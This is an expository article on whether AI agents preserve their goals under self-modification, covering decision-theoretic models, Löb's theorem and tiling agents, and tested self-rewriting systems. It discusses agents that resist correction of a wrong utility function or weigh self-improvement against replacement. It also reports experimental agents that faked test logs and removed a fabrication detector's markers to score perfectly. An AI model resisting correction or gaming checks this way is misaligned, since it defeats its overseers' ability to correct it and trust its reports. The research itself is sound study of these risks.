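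The realistic agent predicts that a successor with v would move at random. Installing v is then worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the agent keeps u.

| Agent | Value of keeping u | Value of installing v | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.6 | 2 | installs v |
| Ignorant | 1.6 | 1.6 | either |
| Realistic | 1.6 | 0.9 | keeps u |

Everitt and colleagues give a similar example of a chess program that sends its moves as text and discovers a bug that lets it send a command to replace its own utility function. A hedonistic program would use the command, and the only remaining risk to it would be that somebody might change the function back. In the worst case, its only goal would be its own survival, and it could be hard to stop. Alternatively, it might be indifferent to being switched off. The paper leaves open when each outcome would occur.

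### The main theorem and what it assumes

The central result concerns a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy, π₁. Let πₜ be the policy that it has at step t, after any number of changes. For every history h that the agent can actually reach,

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Q₁ is the value of an action under the original utility function, including the effects of self-modification. So the agent's later versions may differ from the original in any way, as long as each picks actions that are just as good under the original utility function.

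The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose a successor would play suboptimally after one of the opponent's replies. The agent gives every reply some chance, so handing over to that successor has a lower expected value than continuing with π₁, and an optimal agent will not choose it. Any successor it does choose must therefore act optimally after every reply, and the same argument then applies to that successor's own choice.

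Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The stronger version of the theorem proves this for every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily. The agent also needs no rule against self-modification, which would forbid even harmless rewrites such as one that makes the program faster.

Besides optimality, the theorem depends on an assumption called modification independence. The utility function must not reward or punish a change in itself, and the agent must believe that its percepts do not depend on which changes it has made. The agent must also know what each change would do. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since a realistic agent is defined as one that foresees self-modification and maximises its original utility. The contrast with the other two agents is more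 useful because it shows that an agent preserves its goals only if it foresees what its changes will do and judges them by its present utility function, however intelligent it is.

An agent that meets both conditions can still cause trouble. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what people want, it has a reason to turn itself into an agent that stops learning. It may also remove any part of itself that makes it try unfamiliar actions, because these usually lower its expected score. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself, so the chess program might keep its utility function and still tamper with the program that reports who has won.

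### When an agent is only almost rational

No real AI would find the best action every time. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens to an agent that falls slightly short. They study one whose expected utility at the start is within some small amount ε of the best possible. By step t, the expected future utility it has thrown away can be as large as

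ε / γ^(t − 1)

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the agent starts within 0.01 of the 10 units it could get. The possible loss grows to about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it has reached the full 10 units, so the agent may no longer be achieving anything it originally wanted.

The cause is discounting. Seen from the start, a loss at step 67 counts for less than a thousandth of its size. An agent could plan to work perfectly for 66 steps and then hand over to a successor that never does anything useful. The successor would waste all 10 units available from then on, but discounted to the start, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. That is within the permitted error, so the agent may accept the plan.

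Fixed code helps if the program plans afresh at each step and always comes within ε of the best plan. On reaching step 67, such a program would detect that stopping would lose 10 units, and it would carry on working. Fixed code is not enough by itself, since a fixed program could also contain an instruction to stop working at step 67. A self-modifying agent may have replaced the code that detects the loss before it reaches that step.

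The formula gives an average over everything that might happen, so things can go wrong sooner in a particular case. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose one possible first percept has a probability of one in 1,000. A successor that fails completely after that percept but works perfectly otherwise has an expected loss of only 0.009, so the agent may install it at the first step.

Errors in knowledge do not build up in this way. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent that plans perfectly, but has a utility function that is off by at most ε at each step, loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the numbers above, that is 0.2 out of 10, and it does not grow. The loss is also bounded, by other formulas, for an agent that has slightly wrong beliefs about the world or discounts the future too steeply. Such an agent keeps choosing what is best by its slightly mistaken standards and rejects any change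 that looks worse by them, so goal preservation leaves its mistakes as they are.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imprecise agent would deteriorate. The result also does not matter to someone who really cares so little about the distant future. But designers often use discounting only to make the calculations manageable, and in that case the later losses do matter.

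Setting ε to zero recovers the earlier theorem with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues say this version holds only with probability 1, which would allow exceptions among histories of probability zero. But both papers define the model with finitely many percepts, each with positive probability, so no finite history has probability zero.

### Changes that an agent's present goals recommend

Sometimes an agent can serve its present goals by giving up some of them. Omohundro recognised such exceptions from the beginning. In *Rational agents have universal drives* he mentions a very poor system that accepts payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a system defeated in war that prefers altered goals to destruction. Similarly, if the chess robot's owners will scrap it unless it takes up checkers, it agrees, because playing 50 games of chess a week instead of 100 is better than playing none.

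James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström discuss a broader set of cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). If others can see at least part of an AI's utility function, the function affects how they treat the AI. The AI might then change its function so that it can cooperate, bargain, make believable promises and threats, or resist blackmail.

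Blackmail is the easiest of these to put into numbers. Suppose a blackmailer can destroy something worth 10 to an AI, at a cost of 1 to the blackmailer, and demands a payment worth 4. The AI would lose less by paying than by refusing, so it pays. Suppose instead that the AI had first rewritten its utility function so that giving in to blackmail counted as a loss of 20, and had let everyone read the new code. The blackmailer can see that the AI will refuse and that carrying out the threat would cost 1 and gain nothing. A sensible blackmailer therefore leaves the AI alone, and the AI keeps both the payment and the thing it values. By the AI's original utility function, the rewrite is worthwhile as long as the chance of meeting a blackmailer who carries out the threat anyway is below 40 per cent.

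This does not contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, because a blackmailer who reads the code breaks the assumption that percepts do not depend on the agent's changes to itself. But an AI that deals with people, companies and other AIs would often be in this position, so the assumption is a serious restriction.

A defender of goal preservation can answer that the AI may not need to change its motives. It could adopt a visible policy of never paying blackmailers and still want what it always wanted. This works whenever others can check a policy as easily as a utility function. The defender can also point out that the AI used its original utility function to choose the change, and would have rejected a change that served that function badly. That is true, so the cases are consistent with the basic principle that an agent judges changes by its present motives. They refute only the stronger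 conclusion that it will never change those motives.

It is harder to say how far the changes might go. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that AIs in very competitive surroundings might end up with nearly the same utility function, one suited to influencing other agents. That would count against the strong form of the "orthogonality thesis" in their title, the view that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. When considering the first change, a realistic agent would take such later changes into account as far as it could foresee them.

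### Whether an AI might outgrow its goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a general AI might well come to modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. He observes that engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without human guidance, while philosophers mean something stronger, the capacity to decide for oneself what to aim at. Most writers on the long-term risks of AI think that a machine could not rationally choose a new final goal, because doing so would work against the one it has. Totschnig replies that they rely on doubtful assumptions about what goals and values are.

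This could happen to a goal that depends on a mistaken theory. Imagine that eighteenth-century chemists had built a machine to collect as much phlogiston as possible. Once the machine learned enough chemistry, it would discover that phlogiston does not exist. No action would then serve its goal better than any other, so it would have to give up the goal or decide what in the new theory came closest to phlogiston. Two equally intelligent machines might decide differently.

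The best reply is that designers can avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms that will still apply whatever the agent discovers. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, a utility function assigns numbers to histories of actions and percepts. An agent with such a function can revise its whole theory of the world without changing the number assigned to any history. But the agent then values what it perceives, which gives it a reason to tamper with its own inputs. A goal about the world itself avoids this difficulty but still faces Totschnig's objection, because a discovery about the world could mean that the goal's terms no longer apply.

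A defender might also say that the phlogiston machine has only reinterpreted its goal. This seems right for a small correction, such as a better measurement of the thing that it collects, because the machine can use its old goal to choose the correction. But if the old goal favours none of the candidates, goal preservation cannot guide the choice, even if the change is called a reinterpretation. Totschnig's argument is strongest in that case, and it doesn't show that an AI would abandon a goal that still made sense to it. People sometimes seem to abandon such goals, which is a separate reason to doubt that an AI would keep its own, but the strength of that reason depends on how similar an AI's motives would be to theirs.

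### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, attack the argument on different grounds. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's goals, from ends-rationality, choosing one's goals for good reasons. They argue that because instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for agents with almost any goals, the argument for it can rely only on means-rationality. Means-rationality requires agents to take the necessary means to the goals they have, so an agent that drops a goal no longer needs to take the means to it. They conclude that the agent does not violate means-rationality at any point.

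In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she has no wish to paint and leaves the wall half finished. By the paper's standard she was rational throughout, because she worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

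The critic objects that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall at that moment and knew that her decision would prevent it. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this objection and call it the delay objection. They agree that an agent should not normally deprive itself of something it will need later, but they make an exception when the agent gives up the goal itself. They reason that the agent will no longer have the goal when it goes unmet, so it will never fail at a goal it still has.

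The critic's answer seems better. People are irrational when they don't take a necessary means to their goal, not whenever they fail to reach it, since a careful plan can fail through bad luck. Marian could have taken a necessary means on the first day by pressing the button. If she had thrown away her paint that evening while still wanting a blue wall, everyone would agree that she had made a mistake, even though it would not affect the wall until the next day.

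Another commenter, Seth Herd, doubted that an agent can have a goal that it does not want fulfilled. On this view, an employee who tells the boss that their goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, doesn't really have that goal. Southan agreed that this was the place to look for a challenge to the argument. He defines a goal simply as an end that the agent intends to bring about, so that the definition can cover a superintelligence very unlike a human. He also warned against arguing from moral cases. Someone who believes that murder is wrong has a reason to refuse a pill that would make them want to murder, but a machine with no moral beliefs would lack that reason.

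Several commenters took the argument to be about short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips today, but one also makes the agent want cakes from tomorrow on. An agent that counts only today's paperclips is indifferent between them, while one that counts every paperclip it will ever make keeps its goal. Southan replied that short-sightedness was irrelevant because the paper is about what rationality requires and does not predict what an agent will do. In another reply, Southan found it plausible that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons, such as being built to judge the whole future by its initial values.

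Even if the paper were right, a realistic agent would still keep its goals, because it picks the option that its present function rates highest, whether or not philosophers consider the alternative irrational. The paper does give a reason not to derive goal preservation from rationality alone. The hedonistic agent supports this point, because it also maximises a well-defined quantity without error, yet it discards its original goal at the first opportunity.

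### An AI's fear of its own successor

An AI that wants to keep its goals may have to be careful about becoming more intelligent. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an improved AI would threaten its predecessor just as an AI cleverer than people would threaten people. An AI that understands this has good reason not to improve itself, even if it knows how. Joshua Gans similarly argues that an AI that switches on a more powerful one faces a control problem of its own, and Salib's argument uses this kind of problem to predict what AIs will choose.

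The strength of the motive depends on what the AI expects. Suppose it can achieve 50 per cent of what it wants as it is, and a much improved successor would achieve 90 per cent if it kept the AI's goals and none of it otherwise. Improvement is worth the risk only if the chance that the goals survive is above 50/90, or about 56 per cent. An AI that could not tell whether its successor would share its goals might well decline to improve itself.

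One reply is that an AI has advantages over people, since it can run copies of itself, compare an altered copy with the original, and make many small changes instead of one large one. Whether this makes it confident enough to change itself depends on how well it can foresee the effects, and the undecidability results limit that foresight but don't eliminate it. An AI might also work out how to give a successor the goals it wants before building one, in which case Salib's reason for restraint would no longer apply.

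Competition also weakens the restraint. If the AI expects its makers to replace it soon, or a rival to overtake it, it may achieve only 10 per cent of what it wants by staying as it is. The break-even chance then falls to 10/90, about 11 per cent, so a gamble that was foolish before becomes attractive. People who build AI may be in a similar position.

The argument also applies only to an AI that judges its successor by its own present goals. A hedonistic agent would not mind a successor with different goals, as long as the successor was satisfied, and an ignorant agent would not see the danger. Even a realistic agent need not care about its own survival. If it wants only a certain outcome in the world, it loses nothing by being replaced by a successor that wants the same outcome and is better at producing it.

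### Agents with several goals or an uncertain view of their successors

The case for goal preservation is clearest for an agent with a single utility function that covers everything it cares about. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) criticises the parallel argument that an AI would protect its own existence, on the grounds that an agent may have several final goals and something that serves one of them need not serve the whole set. The same objection can be made to goal preservation, since an agent with a dozen goals might do better overall by deleting one that takes up most of its time.

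This objection can be answered if the agent has exact weights for its goals. Suppose chess counts for 0.7 and checkers for 0.3. The agent may already play no checkers if chess is the better use of its time, and it gains nothing by deleting checkers from its utility function. If conditions change, the deletion could leave it worse off. So it keeps the whole function, including goals it isn't currently pursuing.

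The answer requires exact weights. A machine that wants to play both games, but has no fixed weighting between them, could end up with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 or 0.3 and 0.7. Either would clarify its goals, but the two would lead to quite different behaviour. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to go through this stage before they start to protect their utility functions. Goal preservation gives them no basis for choosing the weights, because the function they would be preserving does not exist yet. None of these theorems addresses the empirical question of whether trained AI systems have anything as definite as a utility function.

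The argument also assumes that the agent knows what its changes will do. Everitt and colleagues make this assumption, and name a theory of agents that have to learn the effects of their changes as the next step. In the match of two games, suppose the realistic agent could not tell whether a new piece of code contained u or v. If it thought each equally likely, installing the code would be worth 0.8 plus the average of 0.8 and 0.1, or 1.25, against 1.6 for keeping u, so it would refuse. But suppose the code would also raise its chance of winning the second game from 80 per cent to certainty if u survived, and the agent was 90 per cent confident that u would survive. Installing the code would then be worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.71. The agent would accept, and one time in ten it would lose u, the goal it had made the change to serve.

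## Whether an AI must prove a change safe before making it

If an agent is 90 per cent confident that its goals will survive each change, the chance that they survive seven changes is about 48 per cent (0.9⁷). An agent that expects to rewrite itself many times might therefore insist on a proof that each change preserves its goals. Gödel's theorems would then limit which changes it could make.

### The Gödel machine

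In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed an AI that changes its own software only after proving that the change would be an improvement. The software has two parts that run side by side. One part interacts with the outside world, and it can be any learning program and can act without proofs. The other part, the proof searcher, writes a candidate program into a reserved area of memory and tries to prove that running it would be better than leaving the software unchanged. If it finds a proof, the machine runs the candidate, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

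The proofs start from axioms that the designers supply. These describe how each instruction changes the hardware's state, which inputs count as reward, the designers' assumptions about the surroundings, the rules of probability, the text of the initial software, and the utility function. The machine can also read part of its memory and add what it holds at that moment as a theorem, without deriving it. The searcher can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, which prevent it from inserting an invalid step.

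Before a rewrite, the machine must prove this inequality for some time t in the near future:

u(switch at t) > u(do not switch at t)

Here u is typically the machine's expected reward over the rest of its life. The time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof and handing over control take time. If t has already passed when the check ends, the machine does not switch.

A machine that doesn't switch now can still switch later, because its proof searcher keeps running and may find something better. Suppose a candidate that ends the search would earn 60 over the machine's life, but another hour of searching would find one worth 80. Not switching is then worth nearly 80, so the inequality is false for the candidate worth 60. This is the idea behind Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, under which any rewrite the machine carries out is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce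 another.

The theorem covers only programs that this particular searcher would go on to find, not better ones that it would never find. Schmidhuber also assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak, because a consistent theory can prove falsehoods. For example, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when someone adds the false axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. The guarantee needs axioms that are true of the machine and its surroundings.

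The initial search runs short proof-writing programs first and gives them more time in each round. In round i, it runs every program w with a prior probability P(w) of at least 2^−i for 2^i × P(w) steps. If every extra bit halves the probability, a 10-bit program gets one step in round 10 and 1,024 steps in round 20. The search takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best such program needs, but the constant grows with 1/P(w), which is more than 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program. The machine could in principle install a faster searcher, but it would first have to use the slow one to prove that the faster one would be better.

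Some useful proofs may be short. The machine doesn't have to calculate either side of the inequality exactly, and it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the time the change takes. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the old one, which is the strictest form of goal preservation.

Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too much time or memory. One can also construct environments and utility functions for which it could never prove any rewrite useful. He replies that people could not do much without a proof either, which is unconvincing because engineers often adopt improvements after testing them. He responds better to Rice's theorem, pointing out that it concerns infinitely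 many possible inputs, while a machine with a finite lifetime deals with a finite number of events.

### Improvements that a proof-checking gate misses

The Gödel machine is one of the gates that accept a change only if it comes with a proof. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate can be sound but must miss infinitely many real improvements. They score a program 1 if it prints 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise, so the one-line program "print 1" improves on every program that scores 0.

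Suppose the gate could accept all of these improvements. A computer could then list every program that scores 0 by going through all valid proofs one by one. It could also list every program that scores 1 by running all programs side by side. Every program would eventually appear on one of the two lists, which would show whether it ever prints 1 and stops. No method can determine that for every program, so the gate must miss some improvements. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them to the first list by hand, so it must miss infinitely many.

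In this example, the missing proofs concern the old program. If the old program can be proved to print 0, then every real improvement on it has a proof, which is a record of the new program printing 1. The gate then misses no improvements, although finding the record may take a long time. The loss is more serious when the standard covers infinitely many situations, such as never getting stuck on any input. No record of a run can establish that, and some successors will meet the standard even though no proof exists that they do. An AI may avoid part of this loss by writing successors in a form that makes proofs easy.

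### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when the successor will itself act on proofs, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let A be any statement. Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only if T can also prove A.

The proof uses a statement that refers to itself, much as a quine does. Let L be the statement "if T proves L, then A". The following reasoning can be carried out inside T:

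1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves that if T proves L, then A.
2. A proof can be checked mechanically, so T also proves that T proves L.
3. From these two results, T proves A.

T has now proved that if it proves L, it proves A. Suppose that T can also prove "if T proves A, then A". Together, these let T prove "if T proves L, then A". That statement is L itself, so T has proved L. T can also prove that it proves L, and from this and L it proves A.

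Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is "0 = 1". Suppose T proves its own consistency, meaning that it never proves 0 = 1. Then T also proves that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot approve its equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They say an agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor of the same kind, which can approve another, and so on.

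Suppose an agent M₁ acts only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building M₂, a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same theory. M₁ cannot work out in advance everything that M₂ will do, or it would hardly need M₂. It can only reason from M₂'s code:

1. The code lets M₂ take an action only after M₂ finds a proof in T that the action achieves the goal. M₁ can read the code and prove this.
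2. M₁ therefore knows that if M₂ takes some action b, then T proves that b achieves the goal.
3. To approve M₂, M₁ must conclude that b really does achieve the goal.
4. For every b that M₂ might take, M₁ therefore needs to prove that if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves it.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for a given b only if T can prove outright that b achieves the goal.

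To approve M₂ in this way, M₁ would have to do the work M₂ was meant to do. This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if M₁ suspects no fault in M₂, and even if M₂ is just M₁ the next day.

A Gödel machine can still make changes whose effects it can trace, such as a speed-up that leaves every result the same. It has more trouble with a rewrite that leaves later decisions to a different proof searcher. As Schmidhuber points out, any proof of his inequality covers all the later changes the rewrite leads to, but Löb's theorem gives a reason to doubt that the machine could often find such a proof.

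An agent can have difficulty relying on an assistant even if the assistant takes no actions. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) adapts an example from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which an agent builds an assistant that only proves theorems in T. The agent may act once it has established A, and the assistant reports a proof of A. The report shows only that T proves A, so the agent has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

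The obvious repair, letting the agent act on "T proves A" wherever it may act on A, works for the assistant but fails when the agent has to combine infinitely many results. Suppose A(n) means that n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can prove that, for every number n, it proves A(n). If n is not such a code, T can confirm this by calculation, and if n is such a code, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But T cannot prove that A(n) holds for every n, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

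A more permissive repair would accept every action, including unsafe ones. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. By this definition, any action that T proves acceptable is acceptable. Löb's theorem then implies that T proves every action acceptable.

### Weaker successors and unspecified numbers

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T plus the principle that everything T proves is true, let T+2 add the same principle for T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+100 can approve one that uses T+99, but after 100 successors, no lower level remains. Starting at an infinite level does not help, because each successor must still use a lower level, whether finite or infinite, and any such descent ends after finitely many steps.

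Each step down also loses some mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones after each cut, and the player eventually wins whichever heads they choose to cut. Ordinary arithmetic can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. With the added principle, it can prove the general statement. Still, a machine could start at level 10¹⁰⁰ and never run out of levels in practice, so this solution is more awkward than impossible.

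Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid the descent. One uses an endless series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each with an axiom that the next one's theorems are true. The plain form of this fails because T₀ can turn any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁ by raising every subscript by one. T₀ can therefore show that its own theorems are true, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

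They therefore weaken the axiom. Tₙ may rely on the next theory only if n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in a stronger theory, such as standard set theory. Arithmetic can confirm this for any particular n but cannot prove it for all n, which blocks the step that raises every number. The agents can now approve one another without end, and none falls below the strength of T. But T₀ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if every n passed the test. It therefore proves that some n fails, so an AI reasoning with T₀ would believe that set theory is inconsistent, which few designers would want.

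Their other construction adds to T a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. If κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement, an agent may accept the statement with κ − 1 in place of κ. When a successor proves that an action is safe for κ steps, its predecessor can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps. The theory is consistent whatever number κ stands for. As a comment on the LessWrong post *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains, these agents never discover anything about κ, including whether it has reached zero, and can always build another agent. However, every conclusion depends on κ being large enough, and it is unclear what κ would mean to an agent that really believed the theory.

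Weaver replaces truth with *assertibility*, which a statement has if there is a perfect justification for it. His axioms let an agent infer "A is assertible" from A, but not the reverse. For statements about assertibility, they also drop the rule that either a statement or its denial must hold. Under these restrictions, a consistent theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The agent may then act on "A is assertible" wherever it may act on A, which handles both the case of the assistant and the case of the statement about every n.

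The agent's confidence in itself is still only as reliable as its axioms. Weaver shows that if the axioms include the false statement that arithmetic is inconsistent, the theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Any statement follows from 0 = 1, so such an agent could justify any action.

Approving a successor that acts is harder than accepting an assistant's theorem, because the agent has to endorse every judgement the successor might make. Weaver gives each agent in the series a slightly different standard. M₁ may act if it is assertible that it is assertible that (and so on, κ₁ times) the goal will be achieved. M₂ needs one repetition fewer, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and M₃ needs one fewer again. M₁ can show that adding one "it is assertible that" to M₂'s standard gives its own, so it can approve M₂. No ordinary whole number could go down by one forever, but the axioms don't specify the value of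 κ₁, and any finite collection of them is true of some large number.

Weaver admits this is nonstandard, and he doubts that the problem has a standard solution as posed. He also suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which could mean limiting which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. That is easier to build, but it gives up full control of the code to keep trust in the result.

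### Agents in a finite universe

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) attributes the obstacle to an unnecessary use of infinite sets. He cites a physical estimate that the universe can hold no more than about 10¹²⁴ bits over the next trillion years. An agent therefore has a finite number of possible observations, actions and programs, and so a finite number of possible successors.

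In a finite domain, "every x is safe" is short for a list of statements, one for each x, so if x has only three possible values, the agent can check three statements. Expanding every "all" and "some" this way turns any statement into a finite calculation that comes out true or false. Such a theory is consistent, and it proves or disproves every statement in its language. Gödel's second theorem does not apply in its usual form, because a statement of consistency covers infinitely many proofs and a finite domain has too few elements to encode them all.

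Hibbard admits that the lists may be far too long. A statement that alternates "for every" and "there is" twenty times, with ten possible values for each variable, expands into 10²⁰ cases. The agent would then have to look for shorter proofs and might not find them. Hibbard regards this as a shortage of resources, different in kind from Gödel's limit.

His argument shows that an agent can choose an action without reasoning about all numbers, but it does not give M₁ an easy way to justify approving M₂. If M₁ checks every case, it again does its successor's work. If it relies on the general fact that theories of finite domains are consistent, it needs a theory that can prove this about its successor's theory. The theory M₁ needs may then have to be stronger than its successor's, as in the descending series.

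Hibbard's more basic objection to proof is that an agent proving something about its surroundings must start from assumed probabilities, including the probability that its own memory is reliable. He thinks the conclusion is therefore no more certain than a statistical estimate, and that insisting on logic makes an agent less efficient. He points out that recent successes in AI came after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning.

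### Self-trust without certainty

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that its analogue for probabilities fails. But self-reference still causes a problem. Let G be the statement "this agent gives G a probability below 50 per cent". If the agent knew its own probabilities exactly, it could not consistently give G any probability, because a value below 50 per cent would make G certainly true and any other value would make it certainly false.

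*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes a way to avoid this problem, now called probabilistic reflection. The agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. It can give G a probability of exactly 50 per cent and remain unsure whether the true value is just below that. Such an agent can describe its own beliefs almost perfectly without contradiction. But no feasible program can produce these beliefs, and the paper did not provide a way to choose successors.

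*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method a computer can use to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The method treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no simple trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. Before anyone calculates a distant digit of π, for instance, the probability assigned to its being a 7 should settle near 10 per cent. The method also provides much of the self-trust that proof could not, because it learns to give a probability near 100 per cent to the claim that its own theory contains no contradiction below a given length, even an enormous one.

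These guarantees hold in the long run and require an impractical amount of computation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that the early beliefs of such a system can be almost anything. Martín Soto and Demski tried to build a decision-maker on this method, but their attempt did not lead to a result about tiling.

*Understanding Trust* instead studies agents that maximise expected utility. One agent trusts another, in the paper's sense, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The agents follow updateless decision theory, under which they respond to each situation in the way they would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

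The result follows almost immediately if such an agent chooses all of its responses at once and outcomes depend only on how it behaves, not on how it produces the behaviour. For every plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already settled every response has no later decision to trust.

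A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself. In their example, the agent must choose a red or a green button twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and otherwise nothing. If it is 90 per cent sure that it will choose red the other time, red has an expected value of $4.50 and green only $1, so it chooses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10.

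Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such problems do not arise, that each self-modification changes exactly one response, and that the agent knows its own decision procedure. With some further conditions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It does not have to predict what it will later choose, so M₁'s difficulty with a more capable successor seems to disappear.

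One of those conditions requires the agent to estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. This brings back part of M₁'s problem, since M₁ could approve M₂ only by working out in advance that M₂'s actions were good.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows the estimate to be wrong by up to ε. The error does not grow in the conclusion, so no self-modification looks better than the alternatives by more than ε. For the agent to tile fully, the error would have to shrink to zero for all of its possible self-modifications together as it learns. The follow-up does not claim that this will happen. Demski and colleagues also doubt that an agent could learn how good a permanent change is, because it never observes all of the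 consequences.

### Systems that test their own rewrites

Schmidhuber used testing to judge self-modifications before he designed the Gödel machine. In his *success-story algorithm*, a program changes itself and occasionally reviews its record. It undoes changes that were not followed by a lasting increase in its rate of reward. If a program earned 2 points an hour before a change and 3 afterwards, the change stays. If the rate later drops to 1, the program may undo the change. Schmidhuber reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe. He considers the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but he supports it with theorems, not experiments.

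Language models have since made it practical to generate changes worth testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that edits its own code without requiring a proof. The agent is ordinary code around a language model. It can rewrite its tools, its instructions to the model and its way of working through a task, but it can't change the model's weights or the procedure that chooses which agents to develop further.

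The system keeps an archive of agents, beginning with one. In each round it picks some of them, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Each chosen agent examines records of its own failures, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code. The system then tests the copy on programming tasks and keeps it if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. A low-scoring version can therefore lead to a good one several generations later, which would be impossible if the system kept only copies that improved on their parents.

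Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included better ways to view and edit files, and trying a problem several times before choosing a solution. Versions without the archive, or with a fixed agent making all the changes, did worse. This is good evidence that a system can make useful changes to itself without proving anything about them, at least when it can measure the results quickly.

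In the same experiments, some agents wrote false logs of running and passing tests, then treated those logs as evidence that their code worked. When the researchers set the system to reduce such fabrications, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on, without solving the problem. The researchers found this in the archived record of changes, which the agent did not control.

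*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), by Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, is based on the observation that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. The system therefore estimates an agent's promise from the scores of all its descendants. This estimate is a statistical substitute for the Gödel machine's inequality, in which a rewrite's value also depends on everything that follows from it. The system beat the Darwin Gödel Machine on programming tasks with less computing time.

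*Hyperagents* (2026), also by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, extends what the system may edit. The part that does the tasks and the part that proposes changes belong to one editable program, so the system can also improve how it improves itself. The paper also reports gains outside programming, including in reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots.

### Whether testing makes the obstacle irrelevant

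People who favour testing can argue that the Löbian obstacle affects a kind of AI that nobody is building. The systems that do rewrite their own code accept changes based on evidence, which Löb's theorem does not prevent. Hibbard argues that a proof about a successor's behaviour would also depend on uncertain assumptions about the world. The sensible question is then how risky each change is and whether the gain is worth the risk.

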